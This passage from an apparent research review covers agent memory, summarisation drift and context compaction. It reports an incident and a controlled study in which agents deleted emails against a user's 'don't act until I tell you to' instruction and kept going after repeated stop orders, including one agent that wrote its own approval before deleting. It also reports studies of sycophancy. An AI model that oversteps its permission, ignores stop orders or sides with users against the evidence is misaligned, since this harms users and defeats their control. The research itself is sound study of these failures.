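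The model could tell the families apart if it had time. When it was free to keep raw examples, it eventually stored some from all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. The agents that had to write lessons wrote them after every eight puzzles. As a safeguard, *MEMOIR* (2026) proposes merging memory entries only if a panel of judges finds that the merged version still supports the relevant answers, though the judges would still have to anticipate which answers will matter.

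A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. After 20 rewrites, the ALFWorld memory recommended the desk lamp for tasks that require examining an object under a light. After 200, it contained the advice "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". Some version of this advice appeared in 21 of the 38 entries, although only 8 of the 48 test chores required a lamp. The memory had also lost the useful tip that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the fridge or sink.

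One of the eight entries in a WebShop memory was an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable". Deleting only that entry raised the number of successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini. With the entry, the agents turned pages more than twice as often. Each figure comes from a single run, but the extra page-turning matches the instruction.

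Overfitting produces lessons that are too narrow. One ALFWorld entry was supposed to cover all tasks that involve heating an object and putting it somewhere, but its instruction was to put the mug in the cabinet "once the target mug is confirmed hot". Other such tasks involve different objects and destinations, such as a shelf or a countertop. In a separate puzzle test, the researchers repeatedly showed a model examples from one family of puzzles. The model kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

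Vote counts may not reveal such errors. In one memory system, a lesson gained votes whenever the model agreed with it or edited it. The top lesson began as specific advice about examining one object with another and ended as "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to guide an agent. By then it had 99 votes, most of them gained by earlier versions with different advice.

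### Sudden collapse

Memory can also decline suddenly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a case they call context collapse. An agent working on AppWorld used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its accumulated advice after each task. At step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the advice to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no advice.

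Similarly, in one of the ALFWorld runs, a single update replaced 50 entries with one and shrank the memory from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The three Qwen models then solved 6, 10 and 13 fewer chores out of 48, with the largest model showing the biggest drop. All three still did better than without memory.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed a system called ACE to prevent such collapses. It stores advice as separate numbered items, and a model proposes small additions or corrections to them. Ordinary software then merges these changes into the list, so no single model reply can replace everything. They report an average gain of 10.6% over strong competing systems on agent tasks. But a model can still write a bad item, such as the mug-and-cabinet entry, which came from an ACE memory.

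### Newer models in charge of their own memory

A stronger model might manage its memory better if it could decide for itself when to edit. The faulty-memory study tested this, again using 50 puzzles, with OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its notes as it liked. Each model used its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps | Change from no memory |
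|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | −10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | +8 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | −10 points |

The paper emphasises the fall from the best point, which overstates the decline. If results vary by chance, the best of several checkpoints will usually be higher than the last one even when performance isn't getting worse. The last column is a fairer measure: two models ended up performing worse with a memory than without one, one performed the same and one performed better. The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, each of which fell from its best point in at least one setting.

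Prompt length doesn't explain the harm. Padding a prompt with unsolved puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.2 for GPT-5.5. Better instructions, written by an automatic method called GEPA, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, mainly by telling the model to treat each lesson "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

### Where rewritten memory still helped

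Agents often did better with lessons than with no memory, even when the lessons worked less well than the records they were drawn from. In four repeats of an ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory, 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 75.3% with ACE. It completed 91.1% with a log of individual trajectories.

In a few cases, agents also scored higher with lessons than with the logs. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE, 68% with no memory and at most 70% with any version of the log. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59% with Agent Workflow Memory and 53% with the full log, though it scored 63% with one smaller selection from the log.

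These logs contained a model's summary of each trajectory, not a verbatim record, so the comparison is between one summary per task and lessons that combine many tasks. This comparison suggests that merging experiences often does harm, but it can't show how much an agent gains from keeping the original wording. The puzzle experiments are better evidence on that question, because their raw examples included the actual grids and code.

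Rewriting also has an advantage when facts change. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a summary rewritten after every task works well when addresses or schedules change, because the new value replaces the old one. A search over accumulated records may return both values, and the agent sometimes acts on the outdated one.

### Copies of copies

*ConCise* (2026) explains mathematically why a lost detail stays lost. Let $Z_k$ be the facts an agent learns in round $k$, and let $\sigma_t$ be its summary after round $t$. If the agent writes each summary from the previous one and never finds the same facts again, then

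$$I(\sigma_t; Z_k) \le I(\sigma_{t-1}; Z_k) \le \cdots \le I(\sigma_k; Z_k),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the summary reveals about the facts. A rewrite can preserve this information or lose it, but never restore it. For example, if each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping the name on a booking, the name has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 2% chance of surviving 400. In a list that the agent only adds to, the name has to survive just one writing.

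*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed this kind of drift by having small language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, with Thai as the other language, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number 50,000 remained in every round, so a check that only compared numbers would have missed the changes in its currency and meaning.

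The rate of distortion depended on the language, the model and the settings. Translation through French distorted the text much less than translation through Thai. When each round passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the statements in the tenth version agreed with the original. Text also lost factual accuracy when the models only rephrased it in English. But when the researchers removed nearly all the randomness from the model's output, translation through French became stable after two rounds. The paper calls distortion unavoidable, which is too strong for that case.

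Stable wording can still be inaccurate, however. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models asked to paraphrase a text 15 times in a row soon began alternating between a few versions. A memory could likewise stop changing after losing something important.

The translation experiments used models with only seven to nine billion weights, but much stronger models also damage text they edit repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of opposite tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original document each time. After 20 edits, the documents from the three best models scored between 71.5% and 80.9% for similarity to the originals.

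A few round trips, each lowering the score by at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, so better models may replace omissions with distortions that are harder to notice. Longer documents also degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. However, these edits are harder than adding a line to a memory file, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

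A size limit can remove a fact that the model has copied faithfully. In an example from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary that included a user's favourite skincare brand. In session 8, the line about the brand began at word 136 of 340. By session 30, it had moved to word 1,164 of 1,255. Every rewrite in the next five sessions exceeded the word limit, so the software cut text from the end, including the line about the brand.

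### Which causes people share

Some of these errors resemble the ones people make. Bartlett's readers changed a strange story to fit what they already knew, and GPT-5.4 fitted new puzzles into its old lessons. This caused harm even when the model could only add lessons, not overwrite them. The advice about mugs and cabinets is also the kind of overfitting that Sun and colleagues' model predicts when a learner consolidates too much.

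Overfitting can't explain the failures on the 19 puzzles, though. An overfitted learner still does well on the examples it learned from, but GPT-5.4 got worse at the same puzzles its lessons came from. The theory of memory loss in *ConCise* doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the model saw every puzzle and its solution again on each pass. But it saw only one puzzle at a time, and the next 18 updates could change whatever it wrote about that puzzle.

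Mixing different experiences protected older knowledge in McClelland and colleagues' slow-learning network, but agents wrote worse lessons when a batch mixed different tasks, because a model can merge two unrelated procedures in a single edit.

Rewriting memory in place causes loss because it overwrites the only copy. If people have two memory stores, a bad general rule in one doesn't erase the evidence against it in the other. An agent that replaces its examples with lessons and then edits the lessons no longer has that evidence. In the original run with 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 refreshed its lessons 50 times without losing accuracy when it worked from the whole set of puzzles each time.

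## When does a compact version serve better than the full record?

A compact version can serve an agent better when its next task differs from the recorded ones, when the full record is too long for the model to read well, or when the answer is a pattern that no single message contains. In several tests on new tasks, agents did better with short lessons than with raw trajectories, though often by only a few percentage points. People also tend to reason from gist, even when they still remember the details. But condensing carries its own risk, since some models side with a user far more often after reading a short profile of that user than after reading the actual conversations.

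### Lessons as guidance on new tasks

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of memory on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. A system called Synapse gave the agent whole trajectories from past tasks. Agent Workflow Memory gave it reusable sequences of steps. ReasoningBank gave it lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice.

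| Model | No memory | Raw trajectories | Workflows | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Part of this lead came from failed attempts, which ReasoningBank uses and the other two systems normally ignore. On the shopping tasks, agents scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, compared with 40.6% with trajectories and 44.4% with workflows. Adding failures raised the score to 49.7% with lessons and 41.7% with trajectories, but lowered it to 42.2% with workflows. A lesson can describe what went wrong, so the agent doesn't have to find the mistake in a raw record of the failure.

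The evidence for transfer between websites is weaker than the paper suggests. On 29 tasks that span several sites, it reports an average gain of 4.6 points over the best competing method, which amounts to only one or two extra tasks per model. On tasks from an unfamiliar domain in Mind2Web, which uses real websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of steps right with lessons and 32.4% with trajectories. It completed fewer than 2% of whole tasks with either.

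Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar advantage for workflows in *Agent Workflow Memory*. Their method replaces specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a product name. With GPT-3.5 on Mind2Web, the agent got 34.6% of steps right with workflows and 30.6% with Synapse's full examples. To test abstraction more directly, they compared the abstract workflows with whole action sequences filtered by simple rules. With GPT-4, the abstract workflows scored 45.1% against 43.4% on Mind2Web, but the two versions were nearly equal on WebArena, at 35.5% and 35.6%.

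Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld with either ACE's itemised advice or as many worked examples as its context window could hold. Its average score was 42.4% with neither, 46.0% with the examples and 59.4% with the advice. This doesn't show that brevity helps, because ACE's playbooks of advice are long. The researchers argue that models, unlike people, do better with detailed advice than with concise rules.

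These results seem to conflict with Zhang, Lin and colleagues' finding that a log of individual trajectories usually worked better than lessons. But their log held summaries, and the agent read all of them, while Synapse supplies full examples. The group's tests also included household chores of a few recurring types, where an old solution often fits a new task. The group recommends testing any distilled memory against the trajectories it came from, which few papers do thoroughly.

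### Why exact steps can mislead

Suppose the travel assistant books a train to Lyon by clicking the second button on a page. That step will fail on another railway's website, but the rule to check the refund terms before paying will still apply.

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a coding agent that ran on GPT-5-mini. They gave it six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to machine-learning research, and three attempts at each task. They stored past tasks in four forms, and on each benchmark the agent could retrieve three memories, all from other benchmarks. The counts below correspond to the paper's percentages.

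| Form of memory | Tasks solved, out of 491 |
|---|---|
| None | 257 (52.3%) |
| Commands and their outputs | 262 (53.4%) |
| Workflow of useful commands | 264 (53.8%) |
| Summary, with reasons for success or failure | 268 (54.6%) |
| Insight, written without task details | 275 (56.0%) |

The scores rise with abstraction, but the differences are small. The raw commands were best or tied for best on three of the six benchmarks, and the insights' overall lead came from two of the other three. When Kim and colleagues kept the format fixed and compared the most general insights with the most task-specific ones, the general ones scored only 1.1 points higher.

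Their analysis of individual cases explains the pattern better than the totals do. When an insight turned a failure into a success, it supplied an algorithm only 5.5% of the time. More often it supplied a working habit, such as inspecting code before editing it or testing a fix. In one case, the agent received the record of a house-price prediction task, which included a command that a software library had rejected. The agent followed the record and made an error of its own. It succeeded when it was given an insight that recommended checking the evaluation rules and adapting to library changes.

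Copying can do more damage when the old task had the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding a living thing, which an agent without memory could solve. A memory system called Hermes retrieved steps for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed them exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. According to the paper, concrete procedures are both powerful and dangerous because an agent can execute them, while abstract advice is safer but weaker. Abstraction isn't the only protection, though. The paper's remedy keeps the procedures and links each one to a warning about its opposite. When rules placed these links, the ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7.

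General rules can mislead too, especially when they omit an assumption. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson about reading long lists from an app, which told the agent to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was five, so it saw five items on the first page, concluded that the list had ended and missed the rest. Many attempts had produced this lesson, but that shows only that the problem was common. The researchers corrected the lesson by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

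### The cost of reading everything

A full record also makes the relevant part harder to use. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark, used questions that shared no words with the passage containing the answer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 models tested, all with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, fell below half their short-input accuracy at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

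Newer models still lose accuracy as inputs grow. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among given options. All three also made least use of evidence near the middle of the input. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000, though the longer inputs had different questions, which may have been harder. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all did worse at the longer length. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

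Accuracy doesn't always decline steadily as the context grows. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy generally fell between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens even though the evidence was always present, but for two Qwen3 models it dropped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

The strongest models can lose much less. GPT-5.5, for example, lost little accuracy in the faulty-memory experiments when unsolved puzzles were added to its prompt. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) estimates a loss of 1% to 2% per 100,000 tokens for Anthropic's Opus-class models, but the figure comes from one set of working sessions and has not been independently confirmed.

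Larger context windows can hold many records, and the best models cope well with padding, but larger windows have done less to reduce interference between similar facts. *Instruction Capacity* describes experiments in which models had to report the latest value of items that kept changing. With the input length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it tracked two items and less than 5% accurate when it tracked 46. Performance on such tasks improved with model size but not with window size.

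A model may also fail to use something it has read. In rushilchugh's *What Agent Memory Actually Fixes (and What It Doesn't)*, GPT-5.5 read all 18 documents in a legal review and met 58.3% of the marking criteria. It met 70.8% when it used either of two systems that search a prepared index. No memory system helped on another task, where the model had already found the decisive documents. These were exploratory tests with few repeats, and the best of several systems will look better than a typical one.

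Such results are a reason for an agent to read less, but it can do that without storing less. It can shorten its input by searching the original text, and plain text search was the best method on two of the ten legal tasks. Price is also a weaker argument for gist than it was, because providers can reuse their processing of text that stays the same between requests. In a test by Zhang, Hu and colleagues with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of ACE's input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%.

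### ReadAgent and the way back to the page

An early system used gists to decide what to read, without giving up the original. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) introduced ReadAgent, which works in four steps:

1. A model reads part of a long text and chooses a natural place to pause between paragraphs. The text between two pauses becomes a page.
2. The model writes a short gist of each page, and the system keeps the gists in order.
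3. When a question arrives, the model reads the gists and picks the pages it needs to see in full.
4. It answers from those pages together with the remaining gists.

The gists work like a detailed table of contents. They preserve the order of events and the overall subject, which a handful of search results may not. But if a page's gist omits the relevant detail, the model has no reason to open that page. An assistant looking for a booking reference could find it through the gist "She has booked her train to Lyon", but it would have no reason to look for an ear operation under "she chatted about her week".

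Later systems use the same idea with different components. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that passes gists from a summarising model to other models, and another that builds up gists of cause and effect in stages. TriMem goes from extracted facts back to the dialogue they came from. ExpeL gives agents that learn from experience both general insights and relevant past trajectories. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that the trajectories are worth keeping because they let an agent inspect the assumptions behind an insight when a new task differs from the old ones, a check that would have helped with the lesson about page limits.

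### Preferences that no message states

The evidence for what kind of hotel the traveller likes may be spread across several sessions. She might have complained about a noisy street in one, asked about breakfast in another and turned down a large chain in a third. A search returns whichever of these messages resemble the question, while a profile can combine them in one line.

How much a compact version helps depends on the model that reads it. On LongMemEval's preference questions, structured memories helped the small GPT-5-nano a great deal, but the stronger GPT-5-mini did well with raw text.

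In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, producing an average of about 34,000 tokens each. Two models then read each student's whole history and guessed the student's political views. 45% of the students rated Claude Sonnet 4's guess as somewhat accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT-4.1 Mini's. These figures may be too high, because people may accept a vague description of themselves. Still, the models often worked out a pattern that nobody had written down for them. An agent that stores the resulting profile doesn't have to repeat that work for every question.

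### When a profile makes a model too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user against the evidence. Jain and colleagues tested for it using ten personal conflicts posted to a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model gave advice with no context, with a student's raw conversations, or with a profile summarizing those conversations. Another model labeled the advice sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

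| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles had a much larger effect than the conversations on three models, but only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could explain some of the difference. Some of the conversations' effect also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic chats raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

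Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, separated the memory from the instruction. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question that the belief would lead it to answer wrongly. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without context:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(\text{user's wrong answer} \mid \text{correct answer without context})$$

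On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time after reading the conversation and 41.2% of the time after reading facts that Mem0 had extracted. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The researchers also ran a test on the moral questions in which they swapped the content and the prompt independently.

| Content | Prompt for using memories | Minimal prompt |
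|---|---|---|
| Extracted memories | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Original conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Both made a difference. The extracted memories raised sycophancy under either prompt, so the instruction to use memories can't be the whole cause.

The loss of the assistant's side of the conversation explains much of the effect. Mem0 tended to store what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake, because the admission came from the user.

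A compact memory can keep the correction. Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted facts with summaries of about the same total length that included both speakers. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend across summaries of many lengths, so what a summary keeps matters more than how short it is. Still, 12.8% is about twice the rate with the full conversation, and the researchers expect the summaries to get worse as old and new claims accumulate.

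### The conditions for gist to win

How far to condense depends partly on the model that will use the result. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM had each model write lessons from its own attempts at AppWorld tasks and merge near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of new tasks with no lessons, 82.7% with a short list of 12 and 89.3% with all 191. Most of the 191 came from a single attempt, and summarisers tend to discard such lessons. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with its full set of 199, but did best, at 55.4%, with about 29 selected for each task. That last gap is only seven tasks out of 168, though the researchers treat only gaps of fewer than five as noise. They also chose the best settings using the test tasks themselves.

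Taken with the other results, this suggests that a compact memory does better when:

- The new task needs the same habits as the old ones but different details, as in Kim and colleagues' transfer between coding benchmarks.
- The raw examples would fill the window. This was the case ACE won on AppWorld, by 59.4% to 46.0%.
- The agent can tell which attempts worked. When ACE learned to label financial terms without seeing correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Exact feedback isn't essential, since ReasoningBank did about equally well with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.
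- The answer is a general preference and the model reading the memory is small, as with GPT-5-nano.
- One rule covers the whole task, or every important fact fits a field that the developer defined in advance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24 as a case where a single reusable rule may be enough.
- The short version keeps corrections and conditions, as Bensal and colleagues' summaries did, and the agent doesn't keep rewriting it.

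## Which instructions are lost when an agent summarises its working context?

When an agent summarises its working context, it usually keeps the task but often loses the constraints that the user attached to it, especially prohibitions and instructions about how to work. Summaries kept 17% of users' constraints in one 2026 study and 81% in another. An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it, since it may never face the situation that the rule covers.

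### How compaction works in current agents

Compaction usually starts when the context window is nearly full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the window, and the default in testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is 90%. Some systems start earlier. The default for Claude models on Amazon's cloud is 150,000 tokens (AWS, *Compaction*). OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, starts at 750,000 tokens if the model has a million-token window (OpenClaw, *Compaction*).

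A model, usually the one doing the task, receives the history and a prompt to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two common prompts. Anthropic's calls for anything that would help the work continue, such as its state, the next steps and what the model has learned, but doesn't mention rules. The other, which comes from the open-source coding agent Pi and is also used by OpenClaw, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own prompt if the default leaves out something that a later turn needs.

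The summarising model may not receive the whole history. OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, half of that space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older ones, each cut to 2,000 characters. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) points out that Pi leaves out the agent's written reasoning.

The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, normally stays unchanged when an agent summarises its context, and many systems also keep the latest messages word for word. After compacting a conversation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, re-reads up to five recently modified files and reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md. However, Anthropic warns that rules for particular folders enter the conversation only when Claude opens a matching file, so their original wording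 is lost when the conversation is summarised.

The agent then resumes from the system prompt, the summary and any messages that the software kept. Pi introduces the summary with a one-line notice that it replaces earlier history. Claude Code also warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. OpenClaw runs routine compactions silently by default, so the user may notice nothing and have no cue to repeat her instructions.

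### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, then Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows it running a command to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's AI-generated database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

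Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The screenshot shows commands and messages but not the summary, so we can't confirm from it what the summary left out. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored her new orders to stop, although it may not have read them until it had finished the commands it was running.

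### Repeating the incident under control

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool that required no approval. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with Pi's prompt and sent a scripted message such as "Keep going." None of these messages authorised a deletion.

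The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100. The agent broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped it (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they continue 20 original histories with five different messages each. The experiment also had no group that worked past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened anyway as the agent neared the end of the inbox. But the difference between 37% and 8% suggests that the missing rule mattered.

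When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The reminder restored the rule but didn't correct the rest of the summary. In the published example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, which a reminder would contradict. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The agent may also have taken "Keep going" as permission, since the rule didn't specify what would count.

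### What 17% retention means

For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints. Some restrict actions ("Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf") or information, and others concern working methods, preferences or the form of the reply. They inserted each constraint into the first user message of 150 long histories, 50 each from ordinary chats, agents using tools, and web research.

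The study measured retention and compliance. Retention is the share of summaries that still state the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged this, and it agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries that both checked. To test compliance, a model reads the summary and a request to which the constraint applies, then picks between a reply that obeys the constraint and one that doesn't. Compliance is the share of these choices that are correct. For example, if a user who wants to approve messages before they are sent asks the agent to email Sarah, the correct choice is to show the user a draft.

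A model that has never seen the constraint still picks the right reply about half the time, so the researchers correct for this:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{reminder}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{summary}}$ is compliance after compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ is compliance with the full history but no constraint, and $c_{\text{reminder}}$ is compliance when the constraint follows the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

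$$\frac{60.7-46.1}{98.4-46.1} \approx 0.28$$

The summary thus delivered 28% of the benefit of a direct reminder.

The 17% figure is an average of very different retention rates.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less useful tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
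| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50% and the other methods averaged 6%, even though GPT-5.4-mini summarised 220,000 tokens at a time and the others summarised 100,000. Keeping only the last five turns could hardly preserve a constraint from the first message. The chat histories were probably the hardest because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, which could make a constraint from the first conversation seem irrelevant by the end.

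Compaction doesn't cause all of the violations. When gpt-oss-120b read the full tool-use history with the constraint in it, it complied 65.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% when it was given a reminder. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions lose force as a conversation grows, while requirements to do something persist. One possible reason is that each reply that meets a requirement gives the agent another example to follow, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The paper puts more weight on the growing amount of text that competes for the model's attention.

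### Length, position and wording

In the tool-use setting, retention was about 90% for the best methods when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and it fell steadily as the history grew. The summaries hardly grew. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about one of 100,000, so a summary of nearly the same length had to cover ten times as much material along with the constraint.

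Constraints near the end of the history survived more often. The table gives retention for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on tool-use histories.

| Where the user stated the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summary prompt, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to the prompt but barely moves the last one, and the first message gains more as a result. This is bad for users who set out their rules at the start, as most people would.

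Firmer wording helped a little. On the same histories, summaries written with Pi's prompt kept 24.4% of plainly worded constraints and 38.3% of those that began "This is an important constraint". Opening with "For the rest of this session" had a similar effect, and using both phrases was barely better than using one. Repeating the constraint also helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions.

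### Keeping constraints in a separate list

Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint helps, but many are still lost. On the chat histories, adding that request to Anthropic's prompt raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by having a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, record standing constraints instead of relying on the summariser. The model reads each user message as it arrives, along with the assistant's previous message in case the user refers back to it. It lists any instruction it judges would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and the software places this list after every summary. The list held 90.3% of constraints in the chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the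 result with a direct reminder.

This is a form of extraction, which lost a great deal of information when systems used it to replace whole conversations. Here the model extracts only one kind of statement, from one message at a time, and a later summary can't overwrite what it finds.

The test probably overstates the extractor's performance, though, because the inserted constraints began by default with "For the rest of this session", the very cue that the extractor looks for. Constraints on actions, where a mistake can do the most damage, had the lowest retention, at 88.2%. Neither measure counts one-off requests that the extractor wrongly records as standing rules. The extractor also only adds entries, so a rule that the user later withdraws would stay on the list.

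### Stronger models on longer work

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models doing real work over many compactions. They used three benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program without its source code (ProgramBench) or train small language models (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

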